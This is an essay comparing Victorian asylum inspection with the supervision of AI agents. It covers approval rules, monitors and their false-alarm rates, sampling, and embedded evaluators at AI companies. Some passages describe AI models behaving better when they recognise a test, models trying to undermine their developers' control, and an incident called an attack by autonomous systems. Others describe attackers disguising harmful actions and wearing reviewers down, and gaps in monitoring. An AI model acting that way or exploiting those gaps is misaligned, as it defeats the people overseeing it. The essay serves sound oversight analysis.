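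The association could publish its limit but could not stop a legislature from adding a wing. A superintendent who obeyed the rule had to turn away the 251st patient, who might then end up in a poorhouse. Legal power over building plans didn't guarantee small asylums either. In England the Home Secretary had to approve all asylum plans, yet in 1891 *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* protested against a new asylum at Claybury, reportedly for 2,000 patients. Even so, it would have allowed 1,000, though it preferred 700 or 800. A limit could hold only if someone was willing to refuse a plan and the patients had somewhere else to go.

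### Limits on agents

Developers and regulators have mostly tried to limit what an AI agent may do, rather than how many agents one person may run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and none sets a maximum number of agents per person. One of the principles, "least privilege", is to give an agent access only to what its task requires.

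Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, had three kinds of limit. It declined some high-risk tasks, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. While it applies, this last rule nearly limits each person to one agent, because nobody can properly watch two at once.

Such limits are easier to enforce than the rule of 250, since a company can build them into every copy of its agent. Refusing a task also usually does less harm than refusing a patient. If an agent won't make a bank transfer, its user can make it herself. But the company can relax the limits when customers want more done, much as the superintendents did when their hospitals filled up. Bengio and colleagues think developers should relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable if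 the evidence is good, but a company under commercial pressure may accept weak evidence.

A limit on the number of agents would also be easy to get around. An employer might allow each programmer five agents, but each of those could start ten more, just as Kirkbride stayed within his limit by opening a second building. Limiting the number of decisions that reach each person would make more sense. If a careful check takes two minutes, a reviewer can do at most thirty an hour, and the agents would have to pause once the queue was full. Their users would lose time, but the agents could wait without suffering, unlike the patients whom full hospitals turned away.

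### Separate asylums for chronic patients

Another way to save the physician's time was to send him only the patients who most needed it. New York already did this badly. The Utica asylum sent the paupers it could not cure back to the poorhouses, within a year or two at most according to VCU Libraries' *Rise and Progress of New York State Care of the Insane*. In 1864 the legislature asked Dr Willard, secretary of the state medical society, to investigate how the insane lived in poorhouses. He reported 1,345 of them in fifty-five counties, excluding New York City and Brooklyn.

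The legislature responded in 1865 by founding an asylum for chronic patients, named after Willard, who had died before the law passed. Utica would treat recent cases, and the Willard Asylum would take chronic patients from the poorhouses for no more than two dollars a week, a limit given in Inmates of Willard's *1864 The Willard Asylum and Provisions For The Insane*. According to the New York State Archives, the asylum's board of trustees took over from the building commissioners in 1869.

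At the Washington meeting George Cook, who owned a private asylum in western New York, defended the plan. He would have preferred ordinary hospitals for everyone, but did not believe the state would ever pay for enough of them. He argued that the real choice was between a cheaper asylum and the poorhouse, where chronic patients were already separate from everyone else. He asked the association to accept special asylums wherever hospitals were unattainable, and cast the only vote in favour.

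His opponents had a letter that Dr Brigham, an earlier superintendent at Utica, had written to Dorothea Dix. Brigham had 200 patients, and for at least a third of them he could not say whether they were curable. Any sorting would therefore send some curable people to an asylum where nobody expected them to recover. He also feared that nobody would find out if the staff there neglected or abused the patients. In an ordinary asylum, some patients got well and left, and he considered this the greatest safeguard against abuse, presumably because they could tell people what they had seen.

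Gray demanded to know whether the savings would come from giving chronic patients inferior doctors, fewer attendants or worse food. Cook replied by reading from one of Gray's own annual reports, in which Gray had predicted "more simple and less expensive arrangements" for chronic patients, though not necessarily in a separate institution. Hospitals also had a practical reason to keep these patients, who did four-fifths of the farm work in Wisconsin. One man there stood motionless in a field for ten days before he began to help, but by autumn he was a valuable worker and much better.

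In 1885 the Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities concluded that Willard's supporters had been right, because the states had never built enough ordinary hospitals to empty the poorhouses. This bears out Cook's prediction about money. It does not answer Brigham, because the Commissioners judged whether patients had places rather than how Willard's staff treated them. The Commissioners were also not neutral, since they had promoted a cheaper kind of asylum themselves. Kankakee, in Illinois, put many of its patients in detached houses. It had room for 1,500 and cost about half as much per patient to build as the usual asylum. The Commissioners admitted that its size was its chief fault, but they accepted it because they thought the alternative was to leave people in jails and poorhouses.

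In 1859 Arlidge described two ways German asylums had separated patients. Under "absolute separation", recent and chronic cases lived in different asylums with different staff. Under "relative connexion", they lived in different parts of one institution, as at Illenau and Halle, under the same doctors. Gray told the Washington meeting that the Germans had tested both methods and that both had failed. Arlidge, who had visited asylums in Germany, thought relative connexion was gaining ground there.

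Arlidge expected some mistakes in sorting and wanted to make them easy to correct. He proposed a "primary" asylum for recent cases and a "secondary" one for most chronic cases, and he would not have labelled anyone incurable. The physician would decide when to move each patient, without a fixed deadline, and could move him back. Some patients recovered after ten or even twenty years. To the objection that a chronic asylum would fill a new patient with despair, Arlidge replied that only 7 to 12 per cent of patients in some of the big county asylums were considered curable, so a newcomer there already lived among hundreds of people who had been there for years.

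Few American states founded separate institutions for chronic patients, but by the 1880s many superintendents wanted cheaper detached buildings for them on the hospital grounds. This was roughly the German arrangement that Gray had dismissed. Kirkbride still disagreed. He had built a cottage for patients in 1854 but never built another, because even the highest officer would make excuses not to visit it on a cold, stormy night. The Commissioners replied that Kankakee had telephones, electric light and detailed daily reports, and that nearly all its escapes and accidents involved patients in the locked hospital. But the patients in the detached houses were the calmest, so they would probably have caused less trouble anywhere.

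### Review by risk

With AI agents, people can sort individual actions. Singapore's official framework for agents recommends human approval when the stakes are high, when the action is irreversible, when the agent is behaving unusually, and when the user has set her own boundary. Microsoft likewise told a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers two kinds of review. The user can approve or refuse an action, or the system can hand the decision to a person, who can change the details or add information before the work continues.

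A reviewer with five requests a day has time to find out what each one would do, but she can only catch mistakes that reach her. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, so she has 585 to review. If she catches four-fifths of the dangerous actions she sees, she stops 72. Of the 28 that go ahead, she missed 18 and never saw the other 10. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 90. The company could set the filter to flag more, but as Turan's capacity model showed, the extra reviews may tire her so much that she stops fewer dangerous actions overall.

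Sorting actions one at a time can also hide a large loss. Suppose a shop requires approval only for refunds over £50, and a fault makes its agents pay £40 to a thousand people who aren't owed anything. The shop loses £40,000 and the manager never sees a request. A limit on the day's total would catch this, but only if someone had thought to set one. Attackers can also study the rules and work around them. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attackers to design harmful actions with harmless-looking summaries, or to wear reviewers down with requests.

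Another danger is that the people who sort cases may save money by sorting them wrongly. English rules of 1842 let workhouses keep insane people who were not dangerous, but described the workhouse as inappropriate for anyone curable. Cox and Marland note that local officials, for whom the workhouse was cheaper, exploited the ambiguity. A company that pays for reviewers and has customers who dislike waiting has a similar reason to classify an AI system's action as low-risk.

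Brigham's worry about undetected abuse applies here. If nobody reviews the actions that the filter lets through, the company hears about a mistake only when someone outside complains, and it may take a lack of complaints as proof that the filter works.

Arlidge's answer to bad sorting was to let patients move back, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is an undo button. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that a person can reverse the whole group at once. An owner who can reverse more of an agent's actions has to approve fewer of them in advance. This works well for edited files but not for an email that the recipient has already read.

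Developers can also sort agents by their record, giving more freedom to those that have done well. In 1856 the English Commissioners in Lunacy recommended something similar, housing working patients in detached rooms near the workshops and laundries. This was partly because one asylum lost an hour and a half a day walking patients to and from their jobs, but the Commissioners also thought the extra freedom helped patients recover and was an excellent test of whether they had. A good record is only evidence about the kinds of cases an agent has already handled, so an agent that has processed a thousand £40 refunds correctly may still mishandle one of £4,000. And unlike a patient, an agent can keep its good record after a company has replaced the model behind it.

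### Patients in cottages, agents with their users

At Gheel, a district in Belgium, insane people boarded with peasant families, usually one or two to a cottage. The villagers had done this for generations, and a medical staff oversaw them. Arlidge admired the patients' liberty and the low cost, but he thought Gheel took the idea too far. It had no central asylum or infirmary, and it sent violent patients, recent cases and epileptics to live with families who could not treat them.

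In Devon, Dr Bucknill boarded a few selected patients with cottagers near the county asylum, and Arlidge wanted other asylums to do the same. The superintendent would choose the patients and supervise the homes, all close enough for him to visit. Retired attendants would make good hosts. Patients could still work on the asylum's land, and anyone who fell ill or became disturbed would go straight back to the asylum. Arlidge thought a family would take a patient for seven or eight shillings a week, or about £18 to £21 a year, compared with his figure of £30 for asylum care. The county would also have to pay for inspection, which would reduce the saving.

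He didn't want to save that money. Parish officials already boarded out many insane paupers wherever they liked, with only nominal supervision, and Arlidge called this a way of hiding them from view. For patients boarded outside the superintendent's area, he wanted a district medical officer who would visit often and answer to the Commissioners in Lunacy rather than the parish. Even with good inspection, boarding out would not have suited everyone. Gray, who disliked the idea, reported that Bucknill himself, after long experience, had found cottages of only limited use.

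Leaving each user to supervise their own AI agent resembles the parish version more than Arlidge's, because usually nobody has decided whether the agent's tasks are suitable for an untrained person to supervise, and nobody checks on the arrangement.

Inspection would first need a way to make that selection. Users could oversee agents that buy groceries on their own, while a bank might need to check the larger transfers of an agent that moves a family's savings. Inspectors would also need a record of what the agent did and a way to tell whose agent it was, both of which are among the principles that Bengio and colleagues set out. Privacy would hinder inspectors, just as it would hinder reviewers employed by Meta.

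An inspector who found a serious fault would also need the power to stop the agent, just as Arlidge's superintendent could take a patient back. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, recommends putting the off switch outside the agent's reach. When people run an agent on their own computers, someone would still have to decide who besides the owner could use the switch.

Arlidge's inspectors would have visited a cottage mainly to check that the family was treating the patient well, which they could have done by looking at him. The people an AI agent harms are often elsewhere, so its inspector would also have to hear from the shops it deals with and the friends whose messages it handles.

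## Supervising through others: trained staff, inspectors, samples and automated monitors

By the 1890s few superintendents could hope to know all their patients, so their profession tried to improve the attendants, who did know them. Doctors lectured to attendants, and the Medico-Psychological Association, the asylum doctors' professional body, gave a nursing certificate to those who passed its examination. In 1901 *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* reported that fifteen of the staff at the Buckinghamshire asylum had passed. The committee that ran the asylum then raised the wages of everyone who held the certificate.

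At the usual British ratio of one attendant to eleven patients, an asylum of 510 would have had about 46 attendants, so fifteen was a good start. The pay rise was sensible too, because Mercier thought a third of attendants left every year. When the doctor asked for news on his round, an attendant who had learned to recognise the early signs of illness could also give him a more useful answer.

The certificate did not give attendants fewer patients or more say in how patients were treated. Buckinghamshire had thirty more patients than it was built for and planned to add 200 beds. Its recoveries were 40.6 per cent of admissions, compared with 42.7 per cent at Nottingham, where the same report mentions no training. One year's rates from two asylums are not enough to tell whether training helped.

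### The Commissioners in Lunacy

Trained attendants could tell a superintendent more about his patients, but somebody also had to check on the superintendent. England's first inspectors of madhouses were five fellows of the College of Physicians, chosen by the College each year to visit the houses within seven miles of London. Their secretary, Richard Powell, described the visits to a parliamentary committee in 1815, and *Collectanea Medica* prints his evidence. The inspectors visited every house at least once a year and looked carefully at the rooms. They often asked who attended a patient, but not whether the treatment was right.

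According to *On the Condition of Lunacy in England*, inspectors who found something wrong could only report it to the College, which had no power to punish anyone. The College hung the report on its premises, where anyone who asked could read it. An Act of 1828 let commissioners in London, and magistrates elsewhere, license private madhouses "if they should think fit", so for the first time they could refuse a licence.

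The Commissioners in Lunacy, who inspected asylums from 1845, had a much bigger job. According to a review of their *Further Report of the Commissioners in Lunacy to the Lord Chancellor*, England and Wales had 177 asylums, hospitals and licensed houses at the start of 1847. *The State of Lunacy in Great Britain* states that by 1862 any one commissioner could visit any asylum at any time, as well as any gaol that might hold an insane prisoner. Any two could order a workhouse to send an insane inmate to an asylum.

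The Commissioners could not get to know the patients. If two of them divided the wards of a 1,000-bed asylum and spent eight hours there, they would have had less than a minute for each patient, perhaps once a year. But they had seen the other asylums, which few superintendents had. A superintendent might honestly believe that he could not manage with less restraint until a Commissioner told him about a similar asylum that did. Arlidge thought this was much of their value. He wrote that they had "gone from place to place, uprooting local prejudices", and he gave them most of the credit for better treatment of the insane. He was not neutral, since he dedicated his book to their chairman, Lord Shaftesbury.

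The Commissioners also discovered problems that local officials had missed or ignored. When they investigated the insane in workhouses, they found widespread mechanical restraint, poor food and no means of exercise. Magistrates sat on many of the boards responsible for these workhouses. In 1859 the Commissioners could only recommend improvements, which Arlidge said left them "practically powerless". He wanted their recommendations to be binding unless the workhouse appealed. The Commissioners were also unaware of many patients. Arlidge estimated that about 2,000 private patients lived singly in people's houses, and the Commissioners knew of fewer than 200.

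The Commissioners had little power over the county asylums, which belonged to the magistrates. *State of Lunacy in England* follows one case up to 1852. The Commissioners criticised an asylum, saw no prospect that the magistrates would fix it, and appealed to the Home Secretary. He forwarded their complaints to the magistrates, who denied that many of the changes were necessary and said they had already made several others. Two Commissioners returned in August 1851 and found the building and its general arrangements much as before. They suggested more changes, but the following March their colleagues found only a few additions. The Commissioners lost the argument over enlarging the Middlesex asylums in much the same way.

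Private asylums could resist too. In 1856 the Commissioners asked their proprietors to keep a list of what each patient paid, presumably to compare the price with the care. The Solicitor-General advised that the request exceeded the Commissioners' legal authority, according to *The "Private Lunacy Committee" and the Commissioners in Lunacy*.

*Proposed Legislation in Lunacy* records Shaftesbury's suggestion that the county courts read out the Commissioners' criticisms in public once a year, to put more pressure on the magistrates. He also wanted the Home Secretary to have more power to stop the "indefinite and enormous increase" of some county asylums. In Scotland, inspectors had a legal duty to see that "the patients do not exceed the proper number", as *New Scotch Lunacy Law* reports. Such a rule could stop an asylum from squeezing in extra beds, but probably not from building another wing.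 In England, the county asylums kept growing even though the Commissioners advised against large ones for half a century.

### Automated monitors

When a company's AI agents act too often for people to follow, an automated monitor, often another AI model, can read each action and flag the suspicious ones for a person. Manheim and Homewood classify such alerts as passive oversight, because nobody acts until one arrives. They add that an alert prevents harm only if somebody can then intervene. The company therefore has to hold a flagged action until a person has reviewed it, or be able to undo it afterwards.

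Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

real alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

That makes about 10,090 alerts. If each takes two minutes to review, the company needs 336 hours of work, or 42 people reviewing for eight hours each. Without the monitor, it would need almost 42,000 people to check every action. The next table shows the results of changing one rate at a time.

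| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts for each real one | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 112 | 42 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10,099 | 102 | 42 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,090 | 12 | 5 |
| 90% | 1% | 100,089 | 1,112 | 417 |

The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. A monitor that catches more harmful actions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would require ten times as many reviewers.

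In the original example, each reviewer sees 240 alerts a day, of which about two are real. These conditions encourage approval fatigue. Early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. If the reviewers did no better, they would stop only 15 of the day's 100 harmful actions. Trained reviewers with time to investigate should do much better, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

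The 2026 results for automated reviewers suggest the rates in the example are realistic. Anthropic's check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and Vaid's AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat. Even if all seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot were mistakes, its reviewer would have wrongly stopped only 0.07 per cent of actions.

But these were three different systems doing different jobs. A monitor needs both a high catch rate and a low rate of false alarms, and none of these results shows both for the same monitor under ordinary conditions. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, and Vaid's reviewer had to recognise only one kind of cheating. A monitor may do much worse with an email that looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the recipient.

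A company can measure a monitor's catch rate by giving it known harmful examples in a closed test system. An asylum superintendent could hardly have tested an attendant this way, by planting a sick patient on the ward. Outsiders can also test monitors. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

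The monitor may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in their safety tests, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the results. A person who doubts a monitor can check individual actions themselves, but can't check ten million of them.

### What a random sample can find

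Someone can still look at a few actions that the monitor has not chosen. If a fault affects a share *p* of interactions, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 interactions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one instance. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires a sample of roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, or 300,000 interactions.

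| How common the fault is | Sample for a 95% chance of including it | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

The table's figures are for a reader who always recognises the fault. One who notices it only half the time needs to read about twice as many interactions.

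Sampling suits faults that are common, visible in the record and not too harmful individually. In the shop whose agents wrongly paid £40 to a thousand people, the manager reviewed only refunds over £50. If the wrong payments made up a tenth of all refunds, a random sample of 29 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The manager would not have needed to guess what might go wrong, as she would when setting a filter. Sampling is nearly useless for an agent that deletes a company's database once in 100,000 tasks, because the database will probably be gone before anyone picks the right record.

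Sampling is also a poor way to find out what a good monitor misses. In the example, the monitor misses ten harmful actions a day among almost ten million that it does not flag. That is about one in a million, so a reviewer would need to sample three million unflagged actions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Testing the monitor on known examples takes much less work, but it can only cover kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

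The timing of a sample also matters. If an update makes every copy of an agent fail on the same day, reviewers will see it in a few records from that day, but a yearly sample may come months too late.

When the Commissioners in Lunacy visited an asylum, they saw only a sample of its days. They could find lasting problems, such as bad food or a shortage of attendants, on any visit, but they would probably miss an attendant hitting a patient once. Their right to visit at any time was valuable because an asylum that knew the date could tidy up first.

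### Tests before release

An AI model may also behave better when it recognises an inspection. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is one of the main difficulties in testing a model before release. These tests are still useful because they cover every copy of the model at once.

According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outsiders tested how well GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, hack computers, deceive people and undermine oversight, among other abilities.

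*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that testing the finished model shortly before release isn't enough. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, so harm may occur before that testing. Apollo says that the cause of a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that final testing could not have caught it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the incident as an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo also objects that models may recognise the tests, and that safety depends partly on the company, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

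Testing the model alone also leaves out the software that turns it into an agent. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Apollo stands to gain from the conclusion that outsiders should work inside AI companies, because it does this work itself. But its point about internal use is hard to rebut, because a test just before release cannot prevent something that happened months earlier.

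### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, with access like that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

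METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and doing so at least warns readers that they cannot check much of the reasoning.

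METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The College of Physicians' inspectors could not have made this kind of criticism, because they did not ask whether a treatment was right.

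OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, including behaviour the company's own monitors may have missed.

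*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for further access, but Transluce can tell the public which requests the company refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that concern Apollo. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

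Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

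The Commissioners in Lunacy saw much less of each place they inspected, but they had the law behind them.

| | Commissioners in Lunacy | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter | By law, at any time | By agreement with the company | By agreement, for six weeks |
| Reach | Every asylum in England and Wales | One company | One company |
| What they can publish | Reports on any asylum | Findings, with some information removed | Findings on released models, with some information removed |
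| What they can order | Transfers from workhouses, but few changes in county asylums | Nothing | Nothing |

METR also examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This gives it some of the Commissioners' ability to compare one place with another, but only as long as each company agrees.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change. If an AI company rejects an evaluator's advice, the evaluator can complain in public, much as the Commissioners could when magistrates rejected theirs in 1852. Publicity may work better on a company that needs customers than it did on magistrates who mainly had to satisfy ratepayers, but the AI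 programmes are too new to tell.

Money could make evaluators less willing to complain. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has another reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

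To keep inspectors independent, Arlidge wanted district medical officers to give up private practice and receive a fixed salary from the Lunacy Board. The Board would appoint them with a government minister's agreement, so that magistrates and parish officials had no say. Only the Commissioners could dismiss them, and only for proven misconduct. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic intends to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.
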